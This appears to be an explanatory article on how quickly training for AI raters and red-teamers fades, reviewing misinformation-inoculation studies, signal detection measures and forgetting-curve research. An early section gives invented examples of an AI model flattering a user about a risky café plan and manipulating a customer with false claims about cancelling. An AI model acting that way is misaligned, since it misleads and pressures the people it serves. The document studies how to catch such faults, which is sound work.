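# How fast training for human raters and red-teamers wears off

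## What raters and red-teamers learn, and how its loss is measured

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on people to judge what the models write. Raters score single answers or pick the better of two. Red-teamers try to make a model fail so its developer can fix the fault. Both jobs take training because the most important faults are often hard to see. An answer can flatter, mislead or get a fact wrong and still read well. This training wears off, so a developer who wants dependable judgements has to decide how often to repeat it.

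No published study seems to have trained AI raters and retested them months later. The nearest evidence comes from other trained skills that researchers have measured more than once, such as resisting misinformation, spotting phishing emails and rating patients. That evidence needs careful interpretation, partly because "the training wore off" can mean several things.

### The two jobs

Raters' choices enter a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, the developer collects many choices between pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If raters as a group are biased toward confident prose, the finished model will probably write confident prose. Hiring more raters does not always help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*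 (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias many raters the same way at once, and a cohort that took the same course on the same day would presumably also lose what it learned at about the same time.

Raters also evaluate systems already in use. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed a firm whose trainers watched 2,611 recordings of an AI agent interviewing job applicants and marked each against a nine-part rubric.

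How much raters have to learn depends on the project. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an Anthropic project that mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and a DeepMind project that asked whether an answer broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Raters without set rules have less to forget, but their judgments can vary more. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a calibration phase in which every annotator received individual feedback and took part in group debriefings. The project admitted only those who agreed closely enough with expert labels, a check that shows what annotators could do at the time but not whether the skill lasted.

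Rating quality can change the data considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency has causes other than faded training, so this result is weak evidence about decay itself, but it suggests that decay would matter.

Red-teaming is less standardised. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of it as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and reports that most employee red-teamers have limited proficiency in fields such as linguistics, history, law and ethics. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in or close to red-teaming in China. One described a day of reading about new AI systems and possible threats, planning and running simulated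 attacks, and then writing a report that suggests fixes to other departments. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience.

Raters and red-teamers both learn to catch sycophancy, manipulation and subtle errors, as in the following invented examples. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answer less accurate or its advice worse. A user writes that she is about to put her savings into a café, with no lease or budget, and asks whether the plan is sound. The model praises her courage and calls the plan well thought out. A manipulative answer steers the user through pressure or false beliefs. When a customer asks to cancel a subscription, the model falsely replies that most people who cancel regret it within a week and that her discount ends tonight. A subtle error can appear in a neatly presented answer. Someone asks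 how many days lie between 20 February and 10 March 2028, and the model lays out its counting neatly and arrives at 18. The right answer is 19, because 2028 is a leap year.

Sycophancy is hard to train against because people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not take their side. The participants were ordinary users, not employed raters, but a rater who forgets the training and relies on ordinary taste would probably start rewarding sycophancy.

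### Forgetting, drift and obsolescence

In the simplest case, training wears off because people forget it. For example, a rater who learned to look for invented deadlines in sales talk might no longer think to look three months later. Practice should help, as should a booster, which is a short repeat or reminder some time after the first training.

Rater drift is a gradual change in how a rater applies the same standard. The rater still knows the guidelines but has become stricter or more lenient. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, contains a small example. Two annotators marked which instances they found annoying, and kept their first label on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats. One annotator labelled 5.6% of instances from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on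 a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Comparing labels with fixed reference answers helps correct such drift, while rereading the instructions would do little.

Drift is also easy to miss with the usual statistics. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared several language models as essay graders. Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56), yet their average severity differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. The same can happen with human raters, because taking ten points off every score doesn't change the correlation. Comparing raters with one another can reveal differences between them, but not a shift they all share. Zhang and Esposito found two reviewers 0.79 standard deviations apart on the same batches, and could correct for the gap because the two overlapped. If both reviewers' standards had moved together, the result would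 have looked exactly like a change in the AI agent. Detecting a shared shift requires seeded items, which are answers with a known verdict that a manager places unannounced in a rater's ordinary work.

Training can also become obsolete when model outputs change, even if raters have forgotten nothing. Suppose a course taught raters to check whether the papers in an answer exist, and newer models cite real papers that do not support the claim. Raters who apply the old check correctly will still pass the bad answer. Red-teamers are probably more exposed to this than raters, because each time a developer fixes a fault they reported, an attack stops working. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed said that harmful content had become "more subtle and implicit". Another described a team whose discussions stayed within an assigned list of keywords, which can leave a team out of date without its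 noticing. The course needs new material, because repeating the old one would restore a skill at finding faults that no longer occur.

It is hard to say how fast a system under test changes. For their interviewing agent, Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current state grows as large as the biggest change they saw around any software release. They call the figure imprecise, and it describes how long a score stays valid, not how long a rater's skill lasts. But it does mean that a yearly refresher could miss a lot of change in the system.

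*Users as Annotators* (2025) lists retraining among the common responses when annotations fall below a quality threshold. Retraining is largely wasted unless the annotators have forgotten something, which a developer can check with one careful retest. The retest needs two sets of answers with agreed verdicts, one from the period of the original course and one from current models. The older set should be new to the raters, who may remember the original test. Raters who have forgotten their training will be worse than before at telling faulty answers from sound ones in both sets. Raters whose standards have drifted will tell them apart about as well as before, but will flag many more or many fewer answers. If raters have trouble only with the current answers, the course is out of date. Real raters will show a mixture of these problems.

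### Inoculation and the forgetting curve

Much of the evidence on fading comes from research on inoculation, or prebunking. This training warns people of a manipulation and shows them weakened examples before they encounter it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea around 1960. He reasoned that people seldom hear arguments against beliefs that everyone around them shares, so they are as unprepared for an attack as someone raised in a germ-free room is for a virus. He thought a small dose of counterarguments, each with its refutation, would prompt them to build a defence.

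McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested ways of protecting health beliefs from attack, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal, on 168 students. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.44 with no attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defence. When students had first read refutations of the arguments used in the attack, belief averaged 12.16. When the attack used new arguments, it averaged 9.96, about the same as with no defence. Adding arguments in favour of the belief raised that figure to between 11.2 and 11.3, and McGuire cites other studies in which refutation gave some protection against new arguments, though less than against familiar ones. The whole experiment took place in a single two-hour session, so the failure against new arguments resembles obsolescence even though almost no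 time had passed.

The basic effect has held up. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students in *Sixty Years Later*, attacking their beliefs two to seven days after the treatment. Belief dropped by 1.40 points among inoculated students and by 2.22 among untreated ones. Fransen and colleagues also stress that modern prebunking often teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques, whereas McGuire strengthened one belief at a time. Rater training is closer to the modern kind, since nobody can refute every bad answer in advance. Komissarov (2026) proposes inoculating people against sycophancy and other distortions in AI output in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, but says the idea is untested there.

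The case for boosters rests on the forgetting curve, which plots how much a person retains against the time since learning. Hermann Ebbinghaus drew the first one around 1880 by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. He later measured retention as savings, so if a list took 25 repetitions the first time and 20 a day later, he had saved 20%. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, had one subject spend 70 hours repeating the experiment and got a similar curve, steep at first and flatter later. Rater training should fade more slowly than nonsense syllables because it has meaning and raters use it at work, but it may well show the same steep early loss.

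### Skill and suspicion

Suppose a test contains 100 faulty answers and 100 sound ones. Ana flags 80 of the faulty answers and 20 of the sound ones, while Ben flags 95 and 50. Ben is more willing to flag an answer, but he is no better at telling the two kinds apart. He would still look clearly better than Ana on a test made up only of faulty answers.

Signal detection theory separates those two things. It treats each answer as producing some degree of suspicion in the rater, who flags it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty answers produce more suspicion on average, but the two spreads overlap. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and the criterion (C) is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point where the two curves cross. With H for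 the share of faulty answers flagged and F for the share of sound ones flagged:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

C = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. Ana's d' is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68, and her C is 0. Ben's d' is about 1.64 and his C is about −0.82. A negative C means the rater is inclined to call things faulty.

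Ben's habit may or may not be worth having. In a thousand ordinary answers, 50 of them faulty, he would catch 47 or 48 of the faulty ones where Ana would catch 40, but he would also flag 475 sound answers to her 190. If a course made raters like Ana flag answers as readily as Ben does, anyone who counted only the faults caught would think it had succeeded. If the raters later went back to flagging fewer answers, they would seem to have forgotten some of what they had learned.

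Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a work shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in their criterion, the threshold for calling an item faulty. Remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity. Radiologists found that different thresholds partly explained why they read the same X-ray differently. The profession instructed them to go through all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the positive ones with a high one, which didn't require them to learn to see better.

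The measure d' is independent of a rater's criterion only if both distributions are normal and equally wide. Researchers can't check this from yes-or-no verdicts, but they can if raters report how sure they are on a graded scale.

### What is left after a delay

Studies of training mostly report an effect size, d, which is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If trained raters average 66 points, untrained raters average 60, and the standard deviation is 12, then d is 0.5. Despite the similar symbol, d' is a different measure, which describes how well one person tells faulty answers from sound ones.

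The retained share, r(t), is the training gain at time t divided by the gain just after training. Suppose trained raters have a d' of 1.70 at the end of the course and 1.45 thirty days later, while untrained raters have 1.00 both times. The gain falls from 0.70 to 0.45, so r is 0.64. Dividing 1.45 by 1.70 would give 0.85, which overstates retention because it includes ability the raters already had. The untrained group also needs a second test, because people can improve at a task just by doing it.

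If the gain decays exponentially, losing the same fraction in every equal stretch of time, its half-life is

h = t ln 2 / ln(1/r)

which comes to about 47 days in this example. The formula is touchy when little has faded. After thirty days, an r of 0.90 implies a half-life of 197 days and an r of 0.95 implies 405, and few studies can tell 0.90 from 0.95.

Dividing the retained gain by the first gain makes strong and weak courses easier to compare, much as Ebbinghaus's savings measure does for memory. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, proved that savings does not depend on how firmly the person first learned the material. Their proof does not cover the retained share of a training gain, so comparisons between courses that began at very different levels need some caution.

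The exponential assumption is the weaker part. Ebbinghaus fitted his own data with a power function and later with a logarithmic one, and both level off more than an exponential. If half the gain is gone after ten days, an exponential leaves 12.5% of it at thirty days and about 0.2% at ninety. A simple power curve through the same point, r = (1 + t)^−0.289, where r is the share of the gain left after t days, leaves 37% and 27%. A half-life is therefore a fair summary near the measured delays but unreliable far beyond them.

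Many studies report only that an effect was "no longer significant" at follow-up. This means the data could not rule out zero, but some of the effect may have remained. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), people played a game that teaches manipulation techniques. The effect was 0.78 standard deviations straight afterwards and 0.24 nine days later (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.50, p = 0.061). The best estimate is that about 31% of the gain was left, but even if the first measurement is treated as exact, the later result is consistent with anything from none to roughly 64%.

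Sample size partly explains why the later result was not statistically significant. The first test included about 320 people and the later one about 240. Had the later group been as large as the first and shown the same effect, the p-value would have been near 0.03, and the abstract would have described the effect as lasting. In very large trials, by contrast, a remaining effect can be statistically significant even when it is too small to be useful.

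## Five experiments on how long resistance to misinformation lasts

Researchers who train people to resist misinformation seldom check later whether the effect has lasted. The meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies, 35 of which measured the effect straight after the training. The fullest evidence on how long it lasts comes from Maertens and colleagues, who ran five experiments, one of them with a game. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed data from 11,759 people in the United States.

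The researchers tried three kinds of training: a text, a game and a short video. They planned tests immediately after the training and at about 10 and 30 days, with a booster for some participants at about day 10. In the three experiments that tested boosters, the typical participant came back after 8 or 9 days and again after 29. The table gives the effect sizes (d).

| Training | Straight after | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
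|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one issue | 0.739 | 0.384 | 0.281 | 0.475 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.779 | 0.244 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video about one technique | 0.295 | no test | 0.230 | 0.250 (same video again), 0.258 (threat video), 0.440 (memory video) |

Each kind of training had its own test, so the table doesn't show that texts work better than videos. It is more useful for comparing the later figures in a row with the first one.

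### A text about one issue

In the text experiment, 1,825 participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the right answer is 97%). Some read a message that set out this consensus and warned about attempts to cast doubt on it, while a control group sorted words. Later, everyone read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, then gave a new estimate.

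Without the message, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%. Among people who had just read the message, the average rose from 84.7% to 92.1% despite the petition. Each participant was tested only once after the training, either on the same day or after one of the delays, so nobody's score benefited from practice on an earlier post-training test.

About half of the effect was gone after 8 days, but 38% remained after 29, a decline roughly like Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve. Maertens and colleagues had expected the effect to be undetectable by day 29. It was still statistically significant, although in their Bayesian analysis the data were only about twice as likely if some effect remained as if none did.

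One group read the same message again at about day 10 as a booster. At 29 days, the message's effect was 0.475 in that group and 0.281 in the group that read it only once. The booster probably helped, but this experiment doesn't establish that it did. The difference of 0.194 had a p-value of 0.085, although its 95% confidence interval, 0.015 to 0.373, excludes zero. The p-value is corrected for multiple comparisons, and the interval apparently is not. The boosted group had also last read the message about three weeks before the test, compared with about four weeks for the other group, so some of the difference may come from having read it more recently.

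Dropout is a problem here and in the other four experiments. About 48% of the people due back at 30 days did not return. The rates were similar across groups, which protects the comparison between trained and untrained people. But people who return for a follow-up are probably more conscientious than those who don't, and they may have remembered the message better. An employer can require its raters to return, so its follow-up would also include the people who forget more.

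### A game about six techniques

In the game, called *Bad News*, players act as someone who makes and spreads fake news, and so learn six common techniques, such as stirring up polarisation and inventing conspiracies. They then rate how reliable they find social media posts that use those techniques. More than two-thirds of the game's effect on these ratings was gone after nine days.

At 29 days there was no significant difference among the control group, the people who had played once and the people who had also played a five-minute refresher (p = 0.073). The groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. Their Bayesian analysis also gave only weak evidence that no effect remained.

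*The Long-Term Effectiveness of Gamified Inoculation* (Maertens, 2025) makes the fast decline more believable. It describes a larger study, with 8,525 participants, of a similar game about vaccine misinformation. Maertens and his colleagues called back different participants each day for 30 days. The effect disappeared within two weeks unless people had a booster.

The text's effect may have lasted longer because readers had less to remember. They needed to recall one fact and recognise one line of attack, and the petition in the test was the kind of thing the message had warned them about. Players of the game had to remember six techniques and spot them in posts on many subjects. A course for AI raters is more like the game in this respect, because raters have to find several kinds of fault in answers they haven't seen before. But a rater who starts work the day after the course gets practice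 that the players never had.

### Videos, and who took the first test

Studies 3, 4 and 5 used videos about a single technique, using emotional language to mislead. The researchers wrote a neutral post and a manipulative post about each of ten news stories. Each participant saw one version of each story, chosen at random, and rated how manipulative it was. Their score, called discernment, reflects how much more manipulative people found the manipulative posts than the neutral ones.

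Maertens and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about how long this training lasts. They write in the abstract that text and video training can stay effective for a month, but in the discussion that the effects of games and videos "lost significance within the first two weeks" without a booster.

Both statements can be true because the studies differed in who took a test on the first day. In Study 3, which had 2,219 participants, some people rated the posts straight after the video and others rated them for the first time two weeks later. In Study 5, which had 2,220 participants, everyone rated posts straight after the video and again at about 29 days, so even those who got no booster video had practised on ten posts on the first day. The effect in that group fell from 0.295 to 0.230, a loss of only 22%. The effect of a video on its own therefore seems to fade within two weeks, while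 the effect of a video followed by a test can last a month. Maertens and colleagues count the first test among the boosters that worked, and cite the contrast between Studies 3 and 5 as evidence.

That contrast is suggestive, but participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. Those in Study 5 were older (53 on average, compared with 46) and had to attend three sessions. Sixty per cent of them dropped out or missed the time window, compared with 36% of those due for a follow-up in Study 3. Study 4 followed 4,821 people, using the same short video and tests at 4, 10 and 30 days, but it had no boosters.

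The small loss in Study 5 may also be an underestimate. The first effect, 0.295, came from all 5,703 people who gave usable answers on the first day, while the later one came from the 2,220 who completed everything. If the people who stayed had initially learned more from the video than the others, their true loss was larger than 22%.

In Study 3, a 30-second version of the video worked about as well as one lasting 1 minute 48 seconds. Maertens and colleagues conclude that trainers might do better to put their resources into top-ups than into longer first lessons. This is reasonable for a lesson about one technique, but the result doesn't justify shortening a rater course as drastically.

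Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) report a much longer-lasting effect in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. They showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation as an advertisement on Instagram in the United Kingdom, and later asked users to identify the manipulation in one invented headline. Between one and ten days after the advertisement, 59.6% of the trained group answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap had not shrunk.

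It is a little suspicious that the gap did not shrink. Instagram does not let researchers assign users to groups purely at random, and only people who had watched at least half of the video could join the trained group. People who watch that much of a public-information advertisement may already be better at this kind of question, and that advantage would not fade over time. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection. They also note that only about 1% of users answered the quiz, and that the people who answered at five months were probably not the ones who had answered before. They suggest that a lesson about a single technique may be easier to remember, which is consistent with the difference between the text and the game. Still, a single question with two possible answers is weak evidence that the effect lasts five months.

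### Memory and threat

McGuire's followers usually explain inoculation through threat. On this account, a warning makes people feel that someone may try to mislead them, which motivates them to build a defence. Maertens and colleagues compared this with a memory account, in which people resist manipulation for as long as they remember what they learned. They combined the two in the memory-motivation model, which goes back to Maertens's doctoral thesis, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2022). According to the model, the warning motivates people, and motivation helps them take in and remember the lesson. Their memory of the lesson then largely determines how well they resist later, and a booster works by refreshing that memory.

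To test this, the researchers quizzed participants on the training and asked how much they agreed with statements about being motivated to resist misinformation. Reading the text twice raised quiz scores at 29 days by 0.741 standard deviations over reading it once, and the refresher game raised them by 0.538 over playing once. Neither booster changed motivation. Memory was also the main factor in a statistical model of the links between training, memory, motivation and resistance. In the text experiment, both memory and motivation predicted resistance directly, while in the game experiment motivation predicted only memory.

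Study 5 tested the effects of threat and memory separately. About nine days after the first video, participants saw either an unrelated control video, the original video again, a threat video or a memory video. The threat video had emotional music and warned of manipulative content online, but did not explain how the manipulation works. The memory video explained the technique again, without the music or the warnings.

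At 29 days, the threat video had added almost nothing to the effect, which was 0.258 with it and 0.230 without any booster. With the memory video, the effect was 0.440, about 1.5 times the effect on the first day. The published figures give a difference of 0.30 points on the rating scale between the memory group and the unboosted group. This is roughly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

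Maertens and colleagues suggest that the threat video failed because people who feel threatened still need to know what to look for, and the video didn't tell them. But the video does not seem to have made people feel more motivated either. The difference in motivation from the unboosted group was 0.019 standard deviations. That makes the experiment a poor test of whether motivation matters. It shows only that this reminder did not produce lasting motivation, because the researchers measured motivation about 20 days after the video, when a brief rise could already have faded.

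One result also fits poorly with the memory account. Watching the original video again raised quiz scores slightly more than the memory video did (0.331 against 0.273, both compared with no booster), but it barely improved resistance, which stood at 0.250. If resistance depended only on remembering the lesson, the repeat should have worked at least as well as the memory video. Perhaps the quiz measured how well people recalled the video rather than how well they could use the idea. Answers to its questions were only loosely related (a reliability of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect), so it may be a rough measure of either. Or perhaps people stopped paying attention when they saw the same clip again.

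Despite these doubts, a refresher email telling raters how dangerous a manipulative model could be will probably do little for their accuracy. A short new explanation of how to recognise a manipulative answer has a better chance of helping, and may even work better than showing the original course again.

### Better judgement or general distrust

In the game experiment, the researchers measured the effect by how people rated misleading posts. A player who came away distrusting everything would rate those posts as less reliable and count as a success, just as Ben, who flagged half of all sound answers, would score well on a test made up of faulty ones. A longer follow-up would not fix this problem.

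Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, showed that this worry was justified. They reanalyzed five published papers about *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, all of which had collected ratings of both true and false items. Some of the papers had left the true items out of the main analysis or had not reported them at all.

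Modirrousta-Galian and Higham separated skill from bias with a method that needs fewer assumptions than d'. Participants had rated each headline from 1 to 7, so the researchers could treat every point on the scale as a possible cut-off between "true" and "fake". For each cut-off, they plotted the share of true items that people had accepted against the share of false items they had accepted. The area under the resulting curve is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always rates true items higher than false ones. The researchers measured bias separately on a scale from −1 (believes everything) to +1 (believes nothing).

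In one experiment with 96 *Bad News* players, the area went from 0.73 to 0.75, a difference well within chance, while bias rose from 0.07 to 0.24. In another, with 58 players, the area stayed at 0.88 and bias moved from −0.16 to 0.14. The largest data set, from 13,564 people who played online, showed a small but clear improvement in skill, from 0.88 to 0.91. However, the game's developers had invented the false headlines in that study and taken the true ones from major news events. Many players would have recognised those events, and they rated the true items close to the top of the scale before playing, which left little room for distrust to show.

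Independent teams have mostly found the same thing. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four repeats of an earlier *Bad News* experiment, each run by a group of Canadian undergraduates. The repeats had 353 participants in total and used more true posts than the original. Players' belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true posts by 0.51, but they did not get better at telling the two apart.

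In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham followed up an Indian study of 1,002 people that had found a sizeable gain in skill. Everyone in that study saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the gain might have appeared because the second set was easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues varied the order of the sets among 150 people, they found no reliable change in skill or bias. Each set had only two true and six false headlines, and the sample was too small to detect a very slight benefit.

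Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), who include two of Maertens's co-authors, replied with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, again separating skill from bias. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, and people did not become more distrustful overall.

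This is a strong reply, though the number 33 makes it look stronger than it is. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all the experiments came from the research group's own work. If they shared a flaw, such as fake items with unrealistically obvious warning signs, adding more of them would not remove it. Stafford still became somewhat more inclined again to think that inoculation works, and that seems about right. The training probably improves judgement a little on average. For *Bad News* in particular, the independent results give good reason to expect that it makes people more suspicious without making them much more skilled.

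Of the three kinds of training that Maertens and colleagues tested, the objection applies mainly to the game. It is weak against the text, because readers moved closer to a correct figure. It is also weak against the videos, because someone who came to distrust all posts equally would give higher ratings to the neutral and manipulative versions alike, and the difference between them would stay about the same (not exactly, since ratings can't go past either end of the scale). The game's effect also seemed to fade fastest. Some of what its players lost in nine days may have been temporary suspicion wearing off, but we can't tell how much from their ratings of misleading posts.

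Seabrooke and colleagues suggest why the game might not teach players to tell true news from false. Players get plenty of practice with false news but very little with true news, and they need both. Some of the techniques are poor clues, since respectable newspapers also print polarised stories. The game also doesn't show players which of their judgements were right. When other researchers added exercises with feedback, players got better at telling true from false, though Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains negligible. A course that shows raters only bad answers has the same defects, and it would be easy to mix in sound answers and tell raters how they did on each.

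### Spotting manipulation and judging truth

Even if people get better at spotting manipulation, they may not get better at judging what is true. Much of the earlier research had used made-up posts that contained no checkable claims. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, used headlines based on real stories, some true and some false, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative for both kinds.

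In five studies with 7,286 participants, a video about emotional manipulation made people better at recognising it, but no better at telling truth from falsehood. When the researchers combined the video with a prompt that drew attention to accuracy, people did get better at this, because they believed more of the true headlines. Two of Maertens's co-authors also worked on these studies, so the video's failure to improve discernment on its own can't be attributed to critics' expectations.

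The same gap could easily appear in rating. For example, a rater might compare two answers to the question about the days between 20 February and 10 March 2028, one with gushing praise for the user's curiosity and the correct count of 19, and the other plain and polite with a count of 18. A rater fresh from a course on flattery would notice the gushing and might well prefer the wrong answer. On this evidence, a course about manipulation should remind raters to check whether an answer is correct, since doing so takes very little effort.

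People may also fail to use what they have learned when nobody asks them to. The preprint *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports five experiments with a simulated feed. Training reduced engagement with emotional posts only when the feed consisted entirely of artificial posts suited to spotting manipulation. Raters are in a better position than someone scrolling through a feed, because judging is their job, but raters who are asked to pick the better of two answers are not being told to look for manipulation either.

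Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watchdog* that the evidence for inoculation comes mainly from static media. Chatbots add a difficulty that headlines don't have, because a manipulative reply can arrive among several helpful ones and the user has to decide what to do during the conversation.

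## Testing people straight after training

The video experiments suggested that testing people on the first day makes training last longer, but the evidence came from comparing people in different studies. In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) made the comparison within a single study, then repeated it with another kind of training. They preregistered both studies.

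In a study with 503 participants, some people watched a training video and rated a set of social media posts straight away. Others watched the video but rated no posts until 48 hours later. After 48 hours, the people who had already rated posts were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.416, p = 0.007), but those rating posts for the first time were no better than the control group (d = 0.010, p = 0.854).

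The other study gave 673 people a game instead, with very similar results. The immediate test strengthened people's memory of the lesson, which may explain those results. Capewell and colleagues also found no sign that unrelated videos shown alongside the training weakened it.

They conclude that training of this kind lasts only if people rehearse and apply what they learned, which is probably too strong. The p-value of 0.007 implies a standard error of roughly 0.15. If the comparison for the untested group was about as precise, the true effect in that group could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. Rehearsal clearly helps, but in the 2025 experiments by Maertens and colleagues, the climate message kept some of its effect for a month with no test in between. Because hardly anyone rehearses an advertisement, the finding about rehearsal does make the five-month effect of a 19-second Instagram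 advertisement harder to believe.

### Repeated tests over three months

An earlier paper, *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021), followed people for longer. Participants played either *Bad News* or Tetris and rated the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7. In Experiment 1 (151 people), they were retested at regular intervals, and the effect of *Bad News* lasted at least three months. In Experiment 2 (194 people), they went two months without a test, after which the effect was no longer statistically significant.

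The average ratings of fake headlines come from *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020) and cover the 118 and 110 people who completed every test. The last column shows how much more ratings had fallen since the pre-game test among *Bad News* players than among Tetris players.

| Test | *Bad News* | Tetris | Extra fall |
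|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Before the game | 3.29 | 3.47 | |
| Straight after | 2.68 | 3.39 | 0.53 |
| First follow-up | 2.62 | 3.37 | 0.57 |
| Second follow-up | 2.48 | 3.31 | 0.65 |
| Third follow-up | 2.49 | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Before the game | 3.14 | 3.41 | |
| Straight after | 2.64 | 3.34 | 0.43 |
| Two months later | 2.90 | 3.32 | 0.15 |

In Experiment 1, the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.84, so the extra fall of 0.53 is an effect of about 0.63 standard deviations. The effect was exactly as large at the end as at the start. In Experiment 2, about 35% of the effect remained after two months.

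People in Experiment 2 also took a test straight after the game, so one immediate test doesn't seem enough to preserve the training for two months. It may slow the loss, though, since players in the 2025 game experiment who took no immediate test had lost about as much after only nine days. Both estimates are imprecise and come from different groups of people, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

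Experiments 1 and 2 differed in more than the number of tests. Experiment 2 began as part of another study and was not preregistered, and nearly everyone who gave their age was between 18 and 24. It lost 43% of its participants, compared with 22% in Experiment 1. Comparing the two experiments therefore gives good evidence that repeated tests help, but only weak evidence of how much they help.

At least some of the fading in Experiment 2 may have been general distrust wearing off rather than a loss of skill. After playing *Bad News*, people became more suspicious of true headlines as well, and their average rating of these fell from 4.62 to 4.23. Two months later it was back at 4.60. If skill is measured as the gap between a person's ratings of true and fake headlines, the players' gain over the Tetris group was slightly larger at two months (0.30 points) than straight after the game (0.16).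 These figures fit the distrust explanation, but they don't show that the players improved, because there were only three true headlines and Maertens and colleagues consider that part of the test unreliable.

The effect in Experiment 1 might also have lasted because people remembered their earlier answers. Experiment 3 tested this by giving 87 new players fresh headlines a week after the game. They rated the fake ones 2.79 on average, almost the same as the 2.83 they had given a different set straight after playing. Seventy players from Experiment 1 rated the same later headlines 2.63, so remembering particular answers can explain at most a small part of the effect over a week.

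*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that inoculation lasts a week or more, and three months or more with brief reminders, which in Experiment 1 were tests.

### Why a test strengthens a lesson

People remember something better after retrieving it from memory than after spending the same time rereading it. Psychologists call this the testing effect and have studied it for about a century. *Retrieval-based learning* (Karpicke, 2025) reviews the research, including a 2006 experiment by Karpicke and Henry Roediger in which students learned a short text in one of three ways. Some read it four times, some read it three times and then wrote down all they could remember, and some read it once and then made three separate attempts to write down all they could remember. Nobody received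 corrections, and the total time was the same for everyone.

Students who had only read the text remembered the most five minutes later, but after a week, those who had read it once and recalled it three times did best. A trainer who compared the methods on the day of the course would have picked the one that worked less well a week later.

Researchers disagree about why retrieval works. Karpicke favours the idea that recalling something adds features of the new occasion to the memory, which gives people more ways to find it again. On another account, a test greatly strengthens people's memory of whatever they retrieve and does nothing for the rest. Rereading strengthens everything a little, so people who reread recall more at first, but after some forgetting only the items that people retrieved in a test are still strong enough to recall.

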